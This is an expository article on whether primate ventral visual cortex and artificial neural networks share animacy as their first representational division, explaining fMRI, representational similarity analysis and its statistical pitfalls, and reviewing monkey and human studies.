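# Animacy as a first division in brains and in neural networks

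## Visual cortex, artificial networks and the question of shared categories

Animacy is the property that separates animals and people from other things. Psychologists, linguists and neuroscientists all use the notion. *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex* (Thorat, Proklova and Peelen, 2019) reports a broad consensus that the high-level visual part of the human brain is organised first by the distinction between animate and inanimate objects. Some artificial neural networks, which are computer programs that learn from examples, show a similar division in their internal activity, though their designers did not build it in.

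This resemblance may be a case of convergence, in which systems that evolved or learned separately have ended up with similar representations. If so, it would support the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that the structure of the world leads a wide range of learning systems to the same summaries of it. Judging this interpretation requires a rough understanding of how the brain processes a picture, what a brain scanner records, how artificial networks learn, and what people mean when they call something animate.

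### From the eye to high-level visual cortex

Signals from the retina pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head. Two pathways lead on from V1. The dorsal pathway runs up into the parietal lobe and mainly helps locate things and guide action. The ventral pathway runs forward along the underside of the occipital and temporal lobes and supports object recognition. In monkeys, it runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex. The corresponding high-level region in humans is the ventral temporal cortex.

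Neurons further along the ventral pathway respond to more complex features. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* (2026) summarises evidence that neurons in V1 respond to short edges at a particular angle, those in V4 to the curvature of an outline, and those in inferior temporal cortex to more complex shapes. Activity in inferior temporal cortex differs from one object to another but is tolerant of changes in an object's position, size, pose and background, according to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014). DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, describe the process as a rapid and largely feedforward cascade, meaning that signals run mostly in one direction.

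Researchers dispute how strictly visual areas respond one after another. *Characterizing Spatiotemporal Population Receptive Fields in Human Visual Cortex with fMRI* (2024) estimates that responses peak about 50 to 110 milliseconds after a stimulus in V1 and about 80 to 200 milliseconds after it in a late ventral area, which is consistent with a sequence. Jacques, Jonas and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, recorded from electrodes in the brains of 140 people who watched six pictures a second, every fifth one a face. Face-specific activity began about 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, at nearly the same moment in the occipital lobe as in the front of the temporal lobe. Selectivity did increase between the two areas. Of the sites with a face-specific response, 18% in the occipital lobe responded only to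 faces, compared with 51% in the anterior temporal lobe. The first study timed the peak of a general visual response and the second timed the onset of a face-specific one, so both can be right. The evidence is stronger for the increase in selectivity than for the idea that each category-selective region responds only after the one behind it.

Almost everyone has a patch of ventral temporal cortex that responds most strongly to faces. Other patches respond most strongly to written words and to places. *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* (2025) describes a coarser arrangement by animacy and real-world object size that extends across these patches.

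### What a scanner records

Most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects a magnetic change in the blood rather than the electrical activity of neurons. When neurons in a piece of cortex become more active, oxygenated blood flows in faster than the tissue consumes the oxygen, and the signal rises. Early researchers working with rodents had speculated that active regions might look darker instead. *What has vision science taught us about functional MRI?* recounts how experiments on people overturned that guess within a couple of years.

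fMRI records its signal in voxels, which are small boxes of tissue. *fMRI Beyond the Clinic* (2004) compares a voxel to a grain of rice, measuring 1.5 by 1.5 by 4 millimetres on the best machines of the time, and estimates that a typical brain contains about 150,000 of them. Scanners have improved since, but a voxel still combines the activity of a very large number of neurons. *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* explains that the signal also follows neural activity by a few seconds and is itself about three seconds wide. fMRI is therefore good for finding where the brain responds differently to two kinds of picture but poor for finding when, so researchers generally measure timing with electrodes on the scalp or inside the brain.

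The simplest way to analyse the data is to average the signal over a region and see which pictures raise it most, but averaging discards the pattern of responses across voxels. Suppose a region had only two voxels, and a picture of a cat evoked responses of 6 and 2 while a picture of a hammer evoked 2 and 6. The average would be 4 for both pictures, even though the patterns differ.

With *n* voxels, each picture yields a list of *n* numbers, **x** = (x₁, …, xₙ). This list is the picture's representation in the region, and it can be treated as a point in *n*-dimensional space. A linear classifier looks for a flat boundary in this space. It finds weights **w** and a constant *b* such that **w·x** + *b* is positive for animate examples and negative for inanimate ones, as nearly as the data allow. The sign gives the category, and the size reflects how far the pattern lies from the boundary. Thorat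 and colleagues showed people blocks of pictures, 36 animate and 36 inanimate, and trained such a classifier on the patterns in ventral temporal cortex. It classified 89.6% of held-out data correctly, where chance was 50%. This shows that the patterns carry the distinction, but not that the rest of the brain uses it.

Averages and patterns can lead to different conclusions from the same recordings. In *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*, Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues (2026) overlaid photographs with visual noise of varying coarseness. The range of coarseness that affected the overall response widened from 2 octaves in V1 to 5 in ventral temporal cortex (an octave is a doubling). The range did not widen when they measured how much the noise impaired decoding of the scenes from the brain signal.

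### Layers, units and training

A unit in an artificial network multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. A layer is a set of units at the same depth. The first layer works on the pixels of the image, and each later layer works on the output of the one before. VGG-16, the network that Thorat and colleagues used alongside their brain scans, has 13 convolutional layers, in which each unit takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, followed by three fully connected layers, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. The output of the last layer gives the name of an object.

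For any one picture, the outputs of all the units in a layer form a list of numbers, as do the responses of the voxels in a brain region. Researchers can tabulate how different every pair of pictures is within each system and then compare the tables, without matching particular units to particular voxels. Such comparisons are fairly new because good models are fairly new. Kar and DiCarlo (2024) recall that in 2013 the field had no computable model that could recognise the objects in an image quickly and accurately, and none that accurately reproduced the intermediate steps of the ventral pathway.

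A network usually starts with random weights. Training means repeatedly presenting examples, measuring an error, and changing every weight slightly to reduce it. The kinds of training differ in what counts as an error.

In supervised training, the network learns from images that people have labelled, and a wrong label counts as an error. Self-supervised training uses images without labels. In a common exercise, one photograph is cropped and recoloured in two ways, and the network should produce similar patterns for the two versions and different patterns for other photographs. Image–text training uses pictures with their captions, and the error is a failure to match each picture to its own caption. A generative model has to produce something. An image generator may learn to remove noise that programmers have added to photographs, and a language model learns to predict missing or upcoming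 words. *Why are human animacy judgments continuous rather than categorical?* (Westbury, 2023) uses an early relative of language models, a network with a single hidden layer of 300 units that learned from the two words on either side of each word in a very large collection of news text.

How a network was trained matters for any claim that it converges with the brain. A network trained on labels such as "spaniel" and "teapot" received human categories along with the pictures, so the labels may be the reason if it separates animals from objects. Captions also carry human categories, though more loosely. Self-supervised networks offer a cleaner but imperfect test, since people still chose what to photograph. Animals and objects also differ in shape, curvature and texture, as *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images* (2026) points out, so a system with any kind of training could separate most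 photographs of them without representing animacy as such.

### What counts as animate

Provisionally, animals and people are animate and everything else is not. An oak tree is therefore inanimate although it is alive, so "animate" does not mean "living". Jozwik, Najarro and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour*, distinguish five properties that people and researchers tend to conflate: being alive, looking like an animal, having agency (roughly, acting towards goals of one's own), having mobility, and being unpredictable. A dog has all five, so the study used 128 images chosen to separate them, including images of robots, plants, organs, shadows and waves. Nineteen people rated each image on each property.

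The raters agreed most on whether something looks like an animal and least on whether it has agency, where they disagreed about robots. They agreed less on how animate something was than on any of the five properties except agency. Their animacy ratings most closely followed their ratings for "being alive" and "having agency", so the ordinary word "animate" seems to draw on two of the properties, including the one people find hardest to judge consistently.

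Radanović, Westbury and Milin (2016), in *Quantifying semantic animacy*, collected ratings of single words in English and Serbian and concluded that animacy is a matter of degree. Li (2025), in *Embedding derived animacy rankings offer insights into the sources of grammatical animacy*, reports that 126 students in the English part rated 72 nouns on a 100-point scale. "Dog" and "mother" averaged above 95, and "worm" and "fly" about 90. According to Westbury, "amoeba" scored about 84 and "virus" 69. An amoeba is alive and moves by itself but does not look like an animal, while it is debatable whether a virus is alive at all.

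Imaginary beings are hard to classify as animate or inanimate for a different reason. A dragon looks like an animal and moves at will, but no dragon has ever been alive. A god has supreme agency but perhaps no body. Westbury reports that imaginary beings as a group averaged 64 out of 100 when people rated how animate they were, and 49 in a separate, larger study in which people rated how alive they were. The studies used different word lists, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is in the expected direction. Li left "god" out of a list of nouns for analysis because it could equally be a human-like being or an abstraction.

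Most words are easy to classify as animate or inanimate. In *Is "earth" an animate thing?*, Félix, Poirier and Pandeirada (2023) had British adults rate 500 words on a seven-point scale from inanimate to animate. Only 8% of the words fell in the ambiguous middle for young adults and 5% for older ones. Groups did disagree about some words. Older British raters put "egg" on the animate side and younger ones on the inanimate side. "Dinosaur" was animate for older Portuguese raters but inanimate for older British ones, perhaps because the British were considering whether any dinosaur is alive today. Differences between people also reflect more than carelessness. In *Individual differences in animacy cognition are reliable and externally valid*, Rissman and Liu (2025) tested 169 Americans twice on whether words name living things. People were generally quicker and more accurate with animals than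 with plants, and the size of a person's animal-plant gap in the first session strongly predicted its size in the second (r = 0.87).

Li notes that the grammars of many languages give another ordering, treating humans as more animate than animals, whereas raters place animals level with humans or above them. Westbury mentions that some stones are grammatically animate in Cree. *When a Stone Tries to Climb up a Slope* concludes from such facts that animacy is a property of how people mentally represent things, not of the things themselves. Radanović and colleagues, however, found that their English and Serbian ratings agreed closely, and they think the most likely reason is that animacy has a biological basis. Agreement between two groups of people cannot settle this, since they have the same kind of brain and deal with much the same animals. Comparing people with an artificial network at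 least removes the shared kind of brain as an explanation for any agreement.

### First in size and first in time

In one sense of "first division", a distinction is first if it accounts for more of the differences between representations than any other distinction does. Which distinction that is can depend on the sample. For example, in hourly temperature readings taken over a year in Moscow, the difference between summer and winter accounts for far more of the variation than the difference between day and night, while near the equator the daily difference is usually larger. Similarly, the largest distinction in a brain region or a network can depend on which pictures the experimenter chose to show.

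A distinction is first in time if it appears before the others. Someone who turns on a radio, for example, can tell almost at once whether it is playing speech or music, but needs longer to recognize the song. For visual categories, time can be measured in milliseconds after a picture appears, months of infancy, or steps of a network's training. The earliest distinction is not necessarily the largest, which may take a long time to develop. When Thorat and colleagues call animacy the first principle of ventral temporal cortex, they mean the main one. Showing that it is also the earliest would require different evidence.

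If brains and artificial networks both split the world first into animate and inanimate, does that show that the split belongs to the world rather than to its observers?

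## How representational similarity analysis compares two systems

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a brain and a network through their tables of differences between pictures. If a cat and a dog evoke similar patterns in the brain while a teapot evokes a very different one, the analyst checks whether the same holds in the network. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* likens this to comparing the layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo. São Paulo is far larger, but the two cities could still have similar layouts.

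### From activity patterns to a table of distances

The analyst shows the same *n* pictures to both systems and records the pattern that each picture evokes. For every pair of pictures, the analyst then calculates how different the two patterns are. The classic measure is one minus the Pearson correlation *r* between the patterns, across voxels or units:

d(i, j) = 1 − r(**x**ᵢ, **x**ⱼ)

The distance is 0 when the two patterns rise and fall together, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are exact opposites. Suppose a region had four voxels, and a cat evoked responses of 6, 2, 5 and 3. A dog that evoked 5, 1, 4 and 2 would be at a distance of 0 from the cat, because its response is 1 lower in every voxel. A hammer that evoked 2, 6, 3 and 5 would be at a distance of 2 from the cat.

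These distances form the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a table with one row and one column for each picture. The diagonal is all zeros and the two halves mirror each other, so n pictures give n(n − 1)/2 separate values, or 15 for six pictures. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) used 62 pictures in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, for a total of 1,891 values.

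The distances can come from ratings instead of recorded activity. Companies often keep the internal activity of their language models private, so Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, asked models to rate how related two things are. They used the names of 67 objects, which give 2,211 pairs, and compared the models' ratings with ratings people had given.

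### Correlating two tables

To compare two systems, the analyst lists the distances from both RDMs in the same order and correlates the lists. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. They think it unsafe to assume a linear relationship between brain distances and model distances, because an fMRI signal may not rise in proportion to the neural activity behind it. Spearman's coefficient, for example, replaces each distance with its rank and correlates the ranks.

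One of the two tables can represent a hypothesis. A category model of animacy has a 0 for every pair of two animals or two objects and a 1 for every pair of an animal and an object. If this model correlates with a brain region's RDM, an animal and an object tend to be further apart in that region than two members of the same group.

Category models need careful handling because almost all their predicted distances are tied. A model that predicts the same distance for hundreds of pairs cannot put those pairs in the wrong order, whereas a more detailed model scores lower whenever noise scrambles the order. Nili and colleagues showed this by simulating an RDM with an animate cluster, an inanimate cluster and some finer structure. They added noise to imitate 12 participants and tested several candidate models against the result. With Spearman's coefficient, two category models scored significantly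 better than the true RDM that had generated the data. The true RDM scored highest with Kendall's τ_A, which subtracts the number of comparisons on which two lists disagree from the number on which they agree, then divides by the total number of comparisons, including ties. In *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025) now recommend a faster coefficient, ρ_a, the average Spearman correlation when ties are broken at random. If a study using Spearman's coefficient ranks a plain animacy model above a detailed network, the coefficient may have favoured the animacy model.

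### High agreement from one shared split

Two systems can have very similar RDMs and still disagree about everything except one coarse division. Take three animals and three objects, with these distances in two imaginary systems:

| Pair | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| cat–horse | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| dog–horse | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| cup–hammer | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| cup–chair | 0.3 | 0.3 |
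| hammer–chair | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| each of the 9 animal–object pairs | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The two systems rank the distances within each group in exactly opposite order. For example, the animal most similar to the dog is the cat in system A and the horse in system B. Yet the 15 distances still correlate across the systems at 0.94 (Pearson) and 0.85 (Spearman). Kendall's τ_A is lower, at 0.40, but so many distances are tied that even comparing system A with itself would give only 0.63.

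The two systems correlate at 0.94 because nearly all the variation in each table comes from the contrast between the 0.9 values and everything else. A model that codes only category, using zeros and ones, correlates with each system at 0.98, more strongly than the systems correlate with each other. It accounts for 97% of the variance in either table. The remaining 3% is the detail, on which the systems are opposed, so it is subtracted and the correlation is 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94.

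Partial correlation can separate the two. It measures how far two tables *A* and *B* agree once the analyst has removed whatever a third table *C* predicts about both:

r(AB·C) = [r(AB) − r(AC) r(BC)] / √{[1 − r(AC)²][1 − r(BC)²]}

The partial correlation between systems A and B, controlling for the category model *C*, is −1. So a correlation between a brain and a network is little evidence that they share detail unless the researchers also report the correlation within groups or after controlling for the category model.

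Researchers more often use partial correlation the other way round, to check whether something simpler explains an apparent effect of category. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, compared an animacy model with fMRI data from infants and adults after controlling for the size, elongation, colour and compactness of the things pictured. In adults, the partial correlation in high-level ventral cortex was still 0.66, so those four features cannot be the whole explanation. However, partial correlation can only control for features that have been measured, and the study did not control for texture or curvature, which also differ between animals and objects.

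### The noise ceiling

Brain data are noisy, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation any model could reach with the data. Nili and colleagues estimate it from how well participants agree with each other. They get an upper bound by correlating each person's RDM with the average of everyone's RDMs. This overestimates the ceiling because the average contains some of that person's noise. Leaving that person out of the average gives a lower bound, which underestimates the ceiling because the average then uses less data. A perfect model's correlation should fall between the two bounds.

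In the data that Storrs and colleagues used, from 24 adults, the ceiling was a correlation of only about 0.4. Their best-fitting networks reached about 0.28 on average, which is fairly good relative to that ceiling. Squaring both correlations gives shares of variance, and by that measure the networks captured roughly half of what any model could.

Ceilings from different studies are not always comparable. O'Doherty and colleagues report a ceiling of 0.91 for the same part of the adult brain, more than twice the ceiling Storrs and colleagues report. O'Doherty and colleagues measured how reliable a whole group's average RDM is, whereas Storrs and colleagues measured how well a model could predict individuals. Averaging removes noise, so correlations with a group average tend to be higher.

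A model can also reach the ceiling without matching the brain in detail. If the distances within each group are so noisy that only the animal–object split recurs from one person to the next, a model that encodes only that split will do as well as any model can. Better data would raise the ceiling, and this model would then fall short of it.

### Trees and maps

Besides correlating RDMs, researchers often draw them, for example as trees made by hierarchical clustering. This method starts with every picture on its own and repeatedly joins the two closest pictures or clusters until only one cluster is left. The top split in the tree is a natural candidate for the first division in size. In the example above, both trees would separate animals from objects at the top, but lower down one would join the cat to the dog and the other would join the horse to the dog.

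Every clustering tree has a top branch, even if the pictures really lie along a smooth continuum. As Nili and colleagues point out, clustering assumes that categories exist, although it does not assume which ones. Multidimensional scaling does not assume categories, and places the pictures on a flat map so that the distances between them match those in the RDM as closely as possible. A clear gap on the map is therefore better evidence of a real division than a branch in a tree. However, reducing many dimensions to two distorts some distances, and neither the map nor the tree is a statistical test.

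Labels also affect how clear the boundary on a map looks. O'Doherty and colleagues marked rubber ducks as animate in their maps because the ducks fell among the animals in every age group. Readers who count a rubber duck as an object would see a less tidy boundary.

### Why "first" depends on the pictures

The share of variance that belongs to a division depends on how many pictures fall on each side of it. Suppose a fraction *p* of the pictures show animals, and animals and objects lie a distance *d* apart along one dimension of the activity. Put the objects at 0 and the animals at *d*. The mean is then *pd*, and the variance is

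p(d − pd)² + (1 − p)(pd)² = p(1 − p)d²

If half of the pictures show animals, this comes to 0.25*d*². If 5% do, it comes to 0.0475*d*², about a fifth as much. Counting pairs gives the same ratio. Of the 4,950 possible pairs among 100 pictures, 2,500 match an animal with a non-animal when the set has 50 animals, and 475 do when it has five.

This can change which division comes first, even though the system itself stays the same. Suppose the same region also separates large things from small ones, half as far apart as animals and objects, and that half of the pictures in either set show large things. Size then contributes 0.25(*d*/2)², or 0.0625*d*². Animacy contributes four times as much as size in the balanced set, but less than size in the set with 5% animals. The two contribute equally when animals make up about 7% of the pictures.

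Studies of animacy tend to use image sets that favour it. Storrs and colleagues' 62 images and the widely used 92-image set are both evenly split between animate and inanimate things, which gives animacy the largest share of variance it can have. A third of O'Doherty and colleagues' categories were animate, which lowers the share by only about a tenth. A balanced set is sensible for detecting a difference between animals and objects, but it cannot show by itself that this difference would be the largest among the things people see in a day. It would help if researchers reported the separation *d* as well as the share of variance, since *d* does not depend on the proportion of animals, though it does depend on which animals and objects they choose.

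### Fixed and reweighted comparisons

So far the network's RDM has entered the comparison as it stands. This is a fixed comparison. In a reweighted comparison, the analyst first adjusts how much each feature of the network counts, so as to match the brain as closely as possible. The adjustment works because squared distances along perpendicular dimensions add up. If d_k(i, j) is the distance between two pictures along feature *k*, the reweighted squared distance is

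D²(i, j) = Σ w_k d_k²(i, j), with every w_k ≥ 0

The weights cannot be negative because, as van den Bosch and colleagues explain, stretching or shrinking a feature cannot bring together pictures that it separates. The analyst must choose the weights using some pictures and people and test them on others, because otherwise a network with enough features could fit the noise.

Fixed and reweighted comparisons measure different things. Storrs and colleagues imagine two networks that have both learned to detect edges. One has about the same number of units for each angle, while the other has most of its units for a single angle. The networks have the same features in different proportions, so their RDMs differ. A fixed comparison would rate at least one of them lower as a model of the brain because of this difference, but a reweighted comparison would not.

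They then measured how much the choice matters. They took nine networks, between 8 and 201 layers deep, that other researchers had trained to name the objects in 1.2 million labelled photographs, and made an untrained copy of each with random weights. They used 3,020 separate photographs to reduce every layer to its 100 most important dimensions, and weighted those dimensions to match the human data. The shares of explainable variance, averaged over the nine networks, were as follows.

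| | Features as they stand | Features reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | 12% | 21% |
| Trained networks | 19–21% | 48% |

The table shows a range because the paper gives both figures. Even the scores in the left-hand column involved some fitting, since the analysis weighted whole layers against each other. Reweighting more than doubled the trained networks' score and made the networks hard to tell apart. Storrs and colleagues conclude that training on labelled photographs gives a network many of the right features, but not in the same proportions as in the brain.

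Reweighting is so permissive that the same nine networks could also match the primary visual cortex, where the human RDMs look quite different, once the analysis gave more weight to earlier layers. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, object more generally to Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict neural and behavioural data. They argue that how well a network predicts activity in inferior temporal cortex is not a good measure of its alignment with that region.

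Suppose one of a network's features separates animals from objects only slightly, while many others vary much more. Giving that feature enough weight makes animacy the largest division, and the reweighted RDM will then resemble the brain's. This match would show that the network contains information about animacy, even though its original first division was something else. Only a fixed comparison, which leaves the weights unchanged, can show that animacy comes first in the network. However, a poor match in a fixed comparison doesn't prove that the brain's proportions are different, because a scanner may pick up some features more strongly than others.

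### Criticisms and replies

Some critics object that the result depends on how the analyst measures distance. One minus the correlation ignores a region's average response. If every voxel responded more strongly to animals by the same amount, the region would distinguish animals, but the correlation distance would not reflect this. This measure can also overstate differences. Van den Bosch and colleagues note that if two pictures evoke only noise in the recordings, their correlation will be near 0 and their distance near 1, although nobody could use the recordings to tell the pictures apart.

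Noise causes trouble for other distances too. It usually pushes patterns further apart, and if some pictures evoke noisier patterns than others, it can change the order of the distances. The standard remedy is to measure every pattern at least twice. Let **a** stand for the patterns from one set of scans and **b** for those from another. The analyst computes

(**a**ᵢ − **a**ⱼ)·(**b**ᵢ − **b**ⱼ)

Noise in one set is independent of noise in the other, so this product averages zero for two pictures with the same true pattern. Individual estimates can be negative, and the analyst should keep them, because replacing them with zeros would bring the bias back. Van den Bosch and colleagues regard such cross-validated distances as standard practice, and Storrs and colleagues used them.

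Dealing with noise does not settle which distance is right. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tried many distances on brain data and found none that was best in every study, according to *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022). Van den Bosch and colleagues respond that the choice should depend on the noise in the data and on what the models predict. That is reasonable advice for comparing models, but a claim that animacy is the largest division in a region would be more convincing if it held for several distances, including one that keeps the average response.

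Dujmović and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that two systems can have matching RDMs while responding to entirely different properties of the pictures. Choosing a different distance measure does not solve this problem. Suppose one system responds only to how shiny things are and another only to their shape. If the shiny things in the set also happen to be similar in shape, as balloons and light bulbs are, the RDMs will match.

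To show that this can happen in practice, they trained copies of a standard network on small photographs, each with one coloured pixel added. The pixel's position indicated the category. These networks classified new photographs perfectly with the pixel and little better than chance without it. The researchers had placed the pixels so that categories far apart in an ordinary network's RDM also had pixels far apart in the picture. With the pixels present, the RDMs of these networks matched those of ordinary networks almost as well as the RDMs of two ordinary networks matched each other. In another experiment, they used small patches instead of pixels and arranged them to follow an RDM from monkey inferior temporal cortex. The networks trained with these patches matched the monkey data as well as ordinary networks did.

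In both experiments the researchers had copied the layout from the RDM they wanted to match, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Their last experiment is harder to dismiss because it used only the familiar hierarchy of categories. They placed pixels for inanimate things near the top of the picture and pixels for animate things near the bottom, with humans on one side and animals on the other, and faces and bodies in separate clusters. A network trained on these pictures matched human inferior temporal cortex as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. The match was significantly worse when the researchers assigned each category a random position. So any property that animals share more with each other than with objects could produce such a match, and real photographs contain many properties that might qualify, such as colour and texture.

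Dujmović and colleagues accept that they have not shown that such a property is behind any published result, and they say they are criticizing the conclusions people draw from RSA rather than RSA itself. Their experiments also suggest a remedy, because the match disappeared when they tested the networks on pictures without the pixel. Testing on more pictures of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, because they would all have had the pixel.

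Defenders of RSA can also reply that it was never meant to reveal mechanisms. An RDM describes which distinctions are available to whatever reads the activity. More precisely, according to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, the full set of distances, suitably corrected for noise, captures the information available to any linear readout, whereas a single classifier captures the information available to just one. On this view, two systems with the same RDM make the same distinctions available for those pictures, however they arrive at them. Grujičić concludes in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that RSA therefore leaves open whether a network recognises objects by the same mechanism as the brain.

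This reply answers some of the criticism better than the rest. Two systems might arrive at the same abstraction by different routes, so a difference in mechanism would not rule out a shared representation of animacy. But the pixel-reading networks' RDMs matched the brain's even though the networks had no representation of animals that survived the removal of one pixel. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, a follow-up by Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024), calls for more studies that manipulate images in theoretically motivated ways. For animacy, that means using pictures of animals that don't look like animals, or of other things that do.

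## The animate–inanimate division in ventral visual cortex

The claim that animacy is the first division in high-level visual cortex rests largely on two experiments. Kiani, Esteky and colleagues (2007), in *Object Category Structure in Response Patterns of Neuronal Population*, recorded from single neurons in two macaque monkeys. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, scanned four people and compared the scans with the recordings from those monkeys. Later experiments support a difference between animals and objects, but some suggest a gradient rather than two separate groups.

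### Recordings from 674 neurons

The two monkeys earned drops of juice by keeping their eyes on a fixed point while they were shown 1,084 colour pictures of isolated things on a grey background. Each picture appeared for about a tenth of a second, with no gap before the next. The researchers used an electrode to record one neuron at a time in the front part of inferior temporal cortex, typically showing every picture ten times. They kept all 674 neurons they could record reliably, whatever the neurons responded to. Neither monkey had learned to sort pictures, but both had grown up in people's homes and then in zoos, so they had probably seen many animals and objects.

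Kiani and colleagues counted each neuron's spikes between 71 and 210 milliseconds after a picture appeared and put all the neurons on a common scale. They measured the distance between each pair of pictures as one minus the correlation between the neurons' responses to them. They then applied hierarchical clustering, using the average distance between pictures in one group and pictures in the other as the distance between groups. The last of the 1,083 steps, which forms the top branch of the tree, joined a mostly animate group to a mostly inanimate one. The top branch was the same when they analysed each monkey separately, and other ways of measuring the distance between groups gave much the same tree.

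The animate branch closely matched the human category. It contained 94% of the animate pictures, and 90% of its pictures were animate. Averaging the two figures gives a score of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for same-sized random sets of pictures. The chance score is high because the whole tree, treated as one branch, contains every animate picture, and more than two-fifths of its pictures are animate.

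Within the animate branch, faces, bodies and hands formed separate groups. Faces divided into primate and non-primate faces, and primate faces into human and monkey faces. The bodies of people, birds and four-limbed animals clustered together, while fish, reptiles and insects formed another cluster. The inanimate branch had much less structure. Cars were the only category in it with a branch of their own, perhaps because differences between kinds of furniture or tools matter little to a monkey.

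Few individual neurons separated animals from objects. Of the 674 neurons, 255 preferred one category or a combination of categories, but only six preferred animate things as a whole and none preferred inanimate things as a whole. The top branch depends instead on graded responses across many neurons. For example, some neurons that responded most to human faces also responded differently to birds' bodies than to objects.

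To test the simpler explanation that animals look alike, the researchers clustered the same pictures by their colours, by the output of a simulated primary visual cortex, and by the output of 674 simulated units, each tuned to a randomly chosen picture. None of these reproduced the categories, which rules out some simple kinds of visual similarity, but more complex shapes could still be responsible. *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure* reaches the conclusion in its title from recordings of 94 neurons in two other monkeys. These were far fewer neurons, from a smaller area of cortex, so the recordings may have missed some category structure. The two results still leave open how much of the monkeys' animate branch is due to shape.

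### The same 92 pictures in people

Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed 92 of the pictures to four people during more than seven hours of scanning in total. The participants had to report the colour of a small cross, which kept their attention off the pictures. The analysis used the 316 voxels in each person's inferior temporal cortex that responded most strongly to pictures in separate scans.

Clustering again separated animate from inanimate things at the top branch in both species, with faces and body parts in separate clusters on the animate side. Fruit and vegetables fell among the inanimate things, so the division is not simply between biological and non-biological things. The agreement between species is striking because one set of data came from electrodes and the other from blood flow. However, the monkey data were the same as before, so this is not a second finding about monkeys.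 Liu, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2013) provide one in *Intrinsic Structure of Visual Exemplar and Category Representations in Macaque Brain*, using fMRI in awake monkeys. Patterns in inferior temporal cortex again separated animate from inanimate things, with a cluster of faces on the animate side.

The dissimilarity matrices for people and monkeys correlated at 0.49 over all 4,186 pairs of pictures. A shared division between animate and inanimate pictures can produce a high correlation by itself, so the correlations within each group of pictures are more informative.

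| Pairs of pictures | Correlation between monkeys and people |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.49 |
| Two animate things | 0.51 |
| Two inanimate things | 0.20 |
| One animate and one inanimate thing | 0.19 |
| Two pictures of humans | 0.66 |
| Two faces, human or animal | 0.31 |
| Two human faces | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Two animal faces | 0.12 (not significant) |

Monkeys and people therefore share more than the animate–inanimate split. Part of the 0.51 correlation for animate things comes from another coarse split, between faces and bodies, but some agreement remains among faces alone. Monkeys and people show no sign of agreement about which human faces resemble each other, although the test was weak because it used only 12 such faces. Agreement about objects is real but slight. These correlations are not corrected for noise, so the true agreement could be higher.

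The animate–inanimate split is much stronger in inferior temporal cortex than in early visual cortex. Kriegeskorte and colleagues converted the human distances to percentiles and compared pairs that crossed the boundary with pairs within a group. On average, the pairs that crossed the boundary were 36 percentile points farther apart in inferior temporal cortex and between 2 and 7 points farther apart in early visual cortex, depending on how many voxels they included.

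They also argue that category must be the dominant influence on the responses, since a more important property would have dominated the map of the pictures. This argument applies only to properties that varied in the set. All 92 pictures showed a single thing on a plain background at about the same size, so the experiment could not have revealed a larger division between, say, objects and landscapes.

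The patterns are related to behaviour in both species. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, found that people tend to judge two objects as similar if the objects evoke similar patterns in human inferior temporal cortex. This region predicted the judgements better than early visual cortex. Kiani and colleagues had trained a third monkey to report whether two successive pictures were identical. It distinguished two pictures more reliably when the patterns they had evoked in the other monkeys' neurons differed more (r = 0.44). Both results make it less likely that the patterns are merely something a computer can decode, but neither proves that the brain uses the animate–inanimate distinction itself.

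### Where the division lies on the cortex

In human ventral temporal cortex, animals and people evoke stronger responses in the lateral part, towards the side of the head, and most inanimate things in the medial part, towards the midline. The best-known patches are one on the lateral side that responds most strongly to faces and one on the medial side that responds most strongly to places. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues excluded both, their results hardly changed, so the distinction extends well beyond these patches.

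*High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe* mentions proposals that such patches lie along coarse gradients of animacy and object size. Size here means real-world size, so a piano is large and a key is small even if their pictures are equally big. *Tripartite Organization of the Ventral Stream by Animacy and Object Size* (Konkle and Caramazza, 2013) compared responses to big and small animals and objects. It found one zone that preferred big objects, another that preferred small objects, and a zone for animals of any size between them. The small-object zone lies on the lateral side of the animal zone, so it is a simplification to say that animate things are represented laterally and inanimate things medially. Size mattered only among objects, which fits a hierarchy in which animacy comes first and size subdivides the inanimate side.

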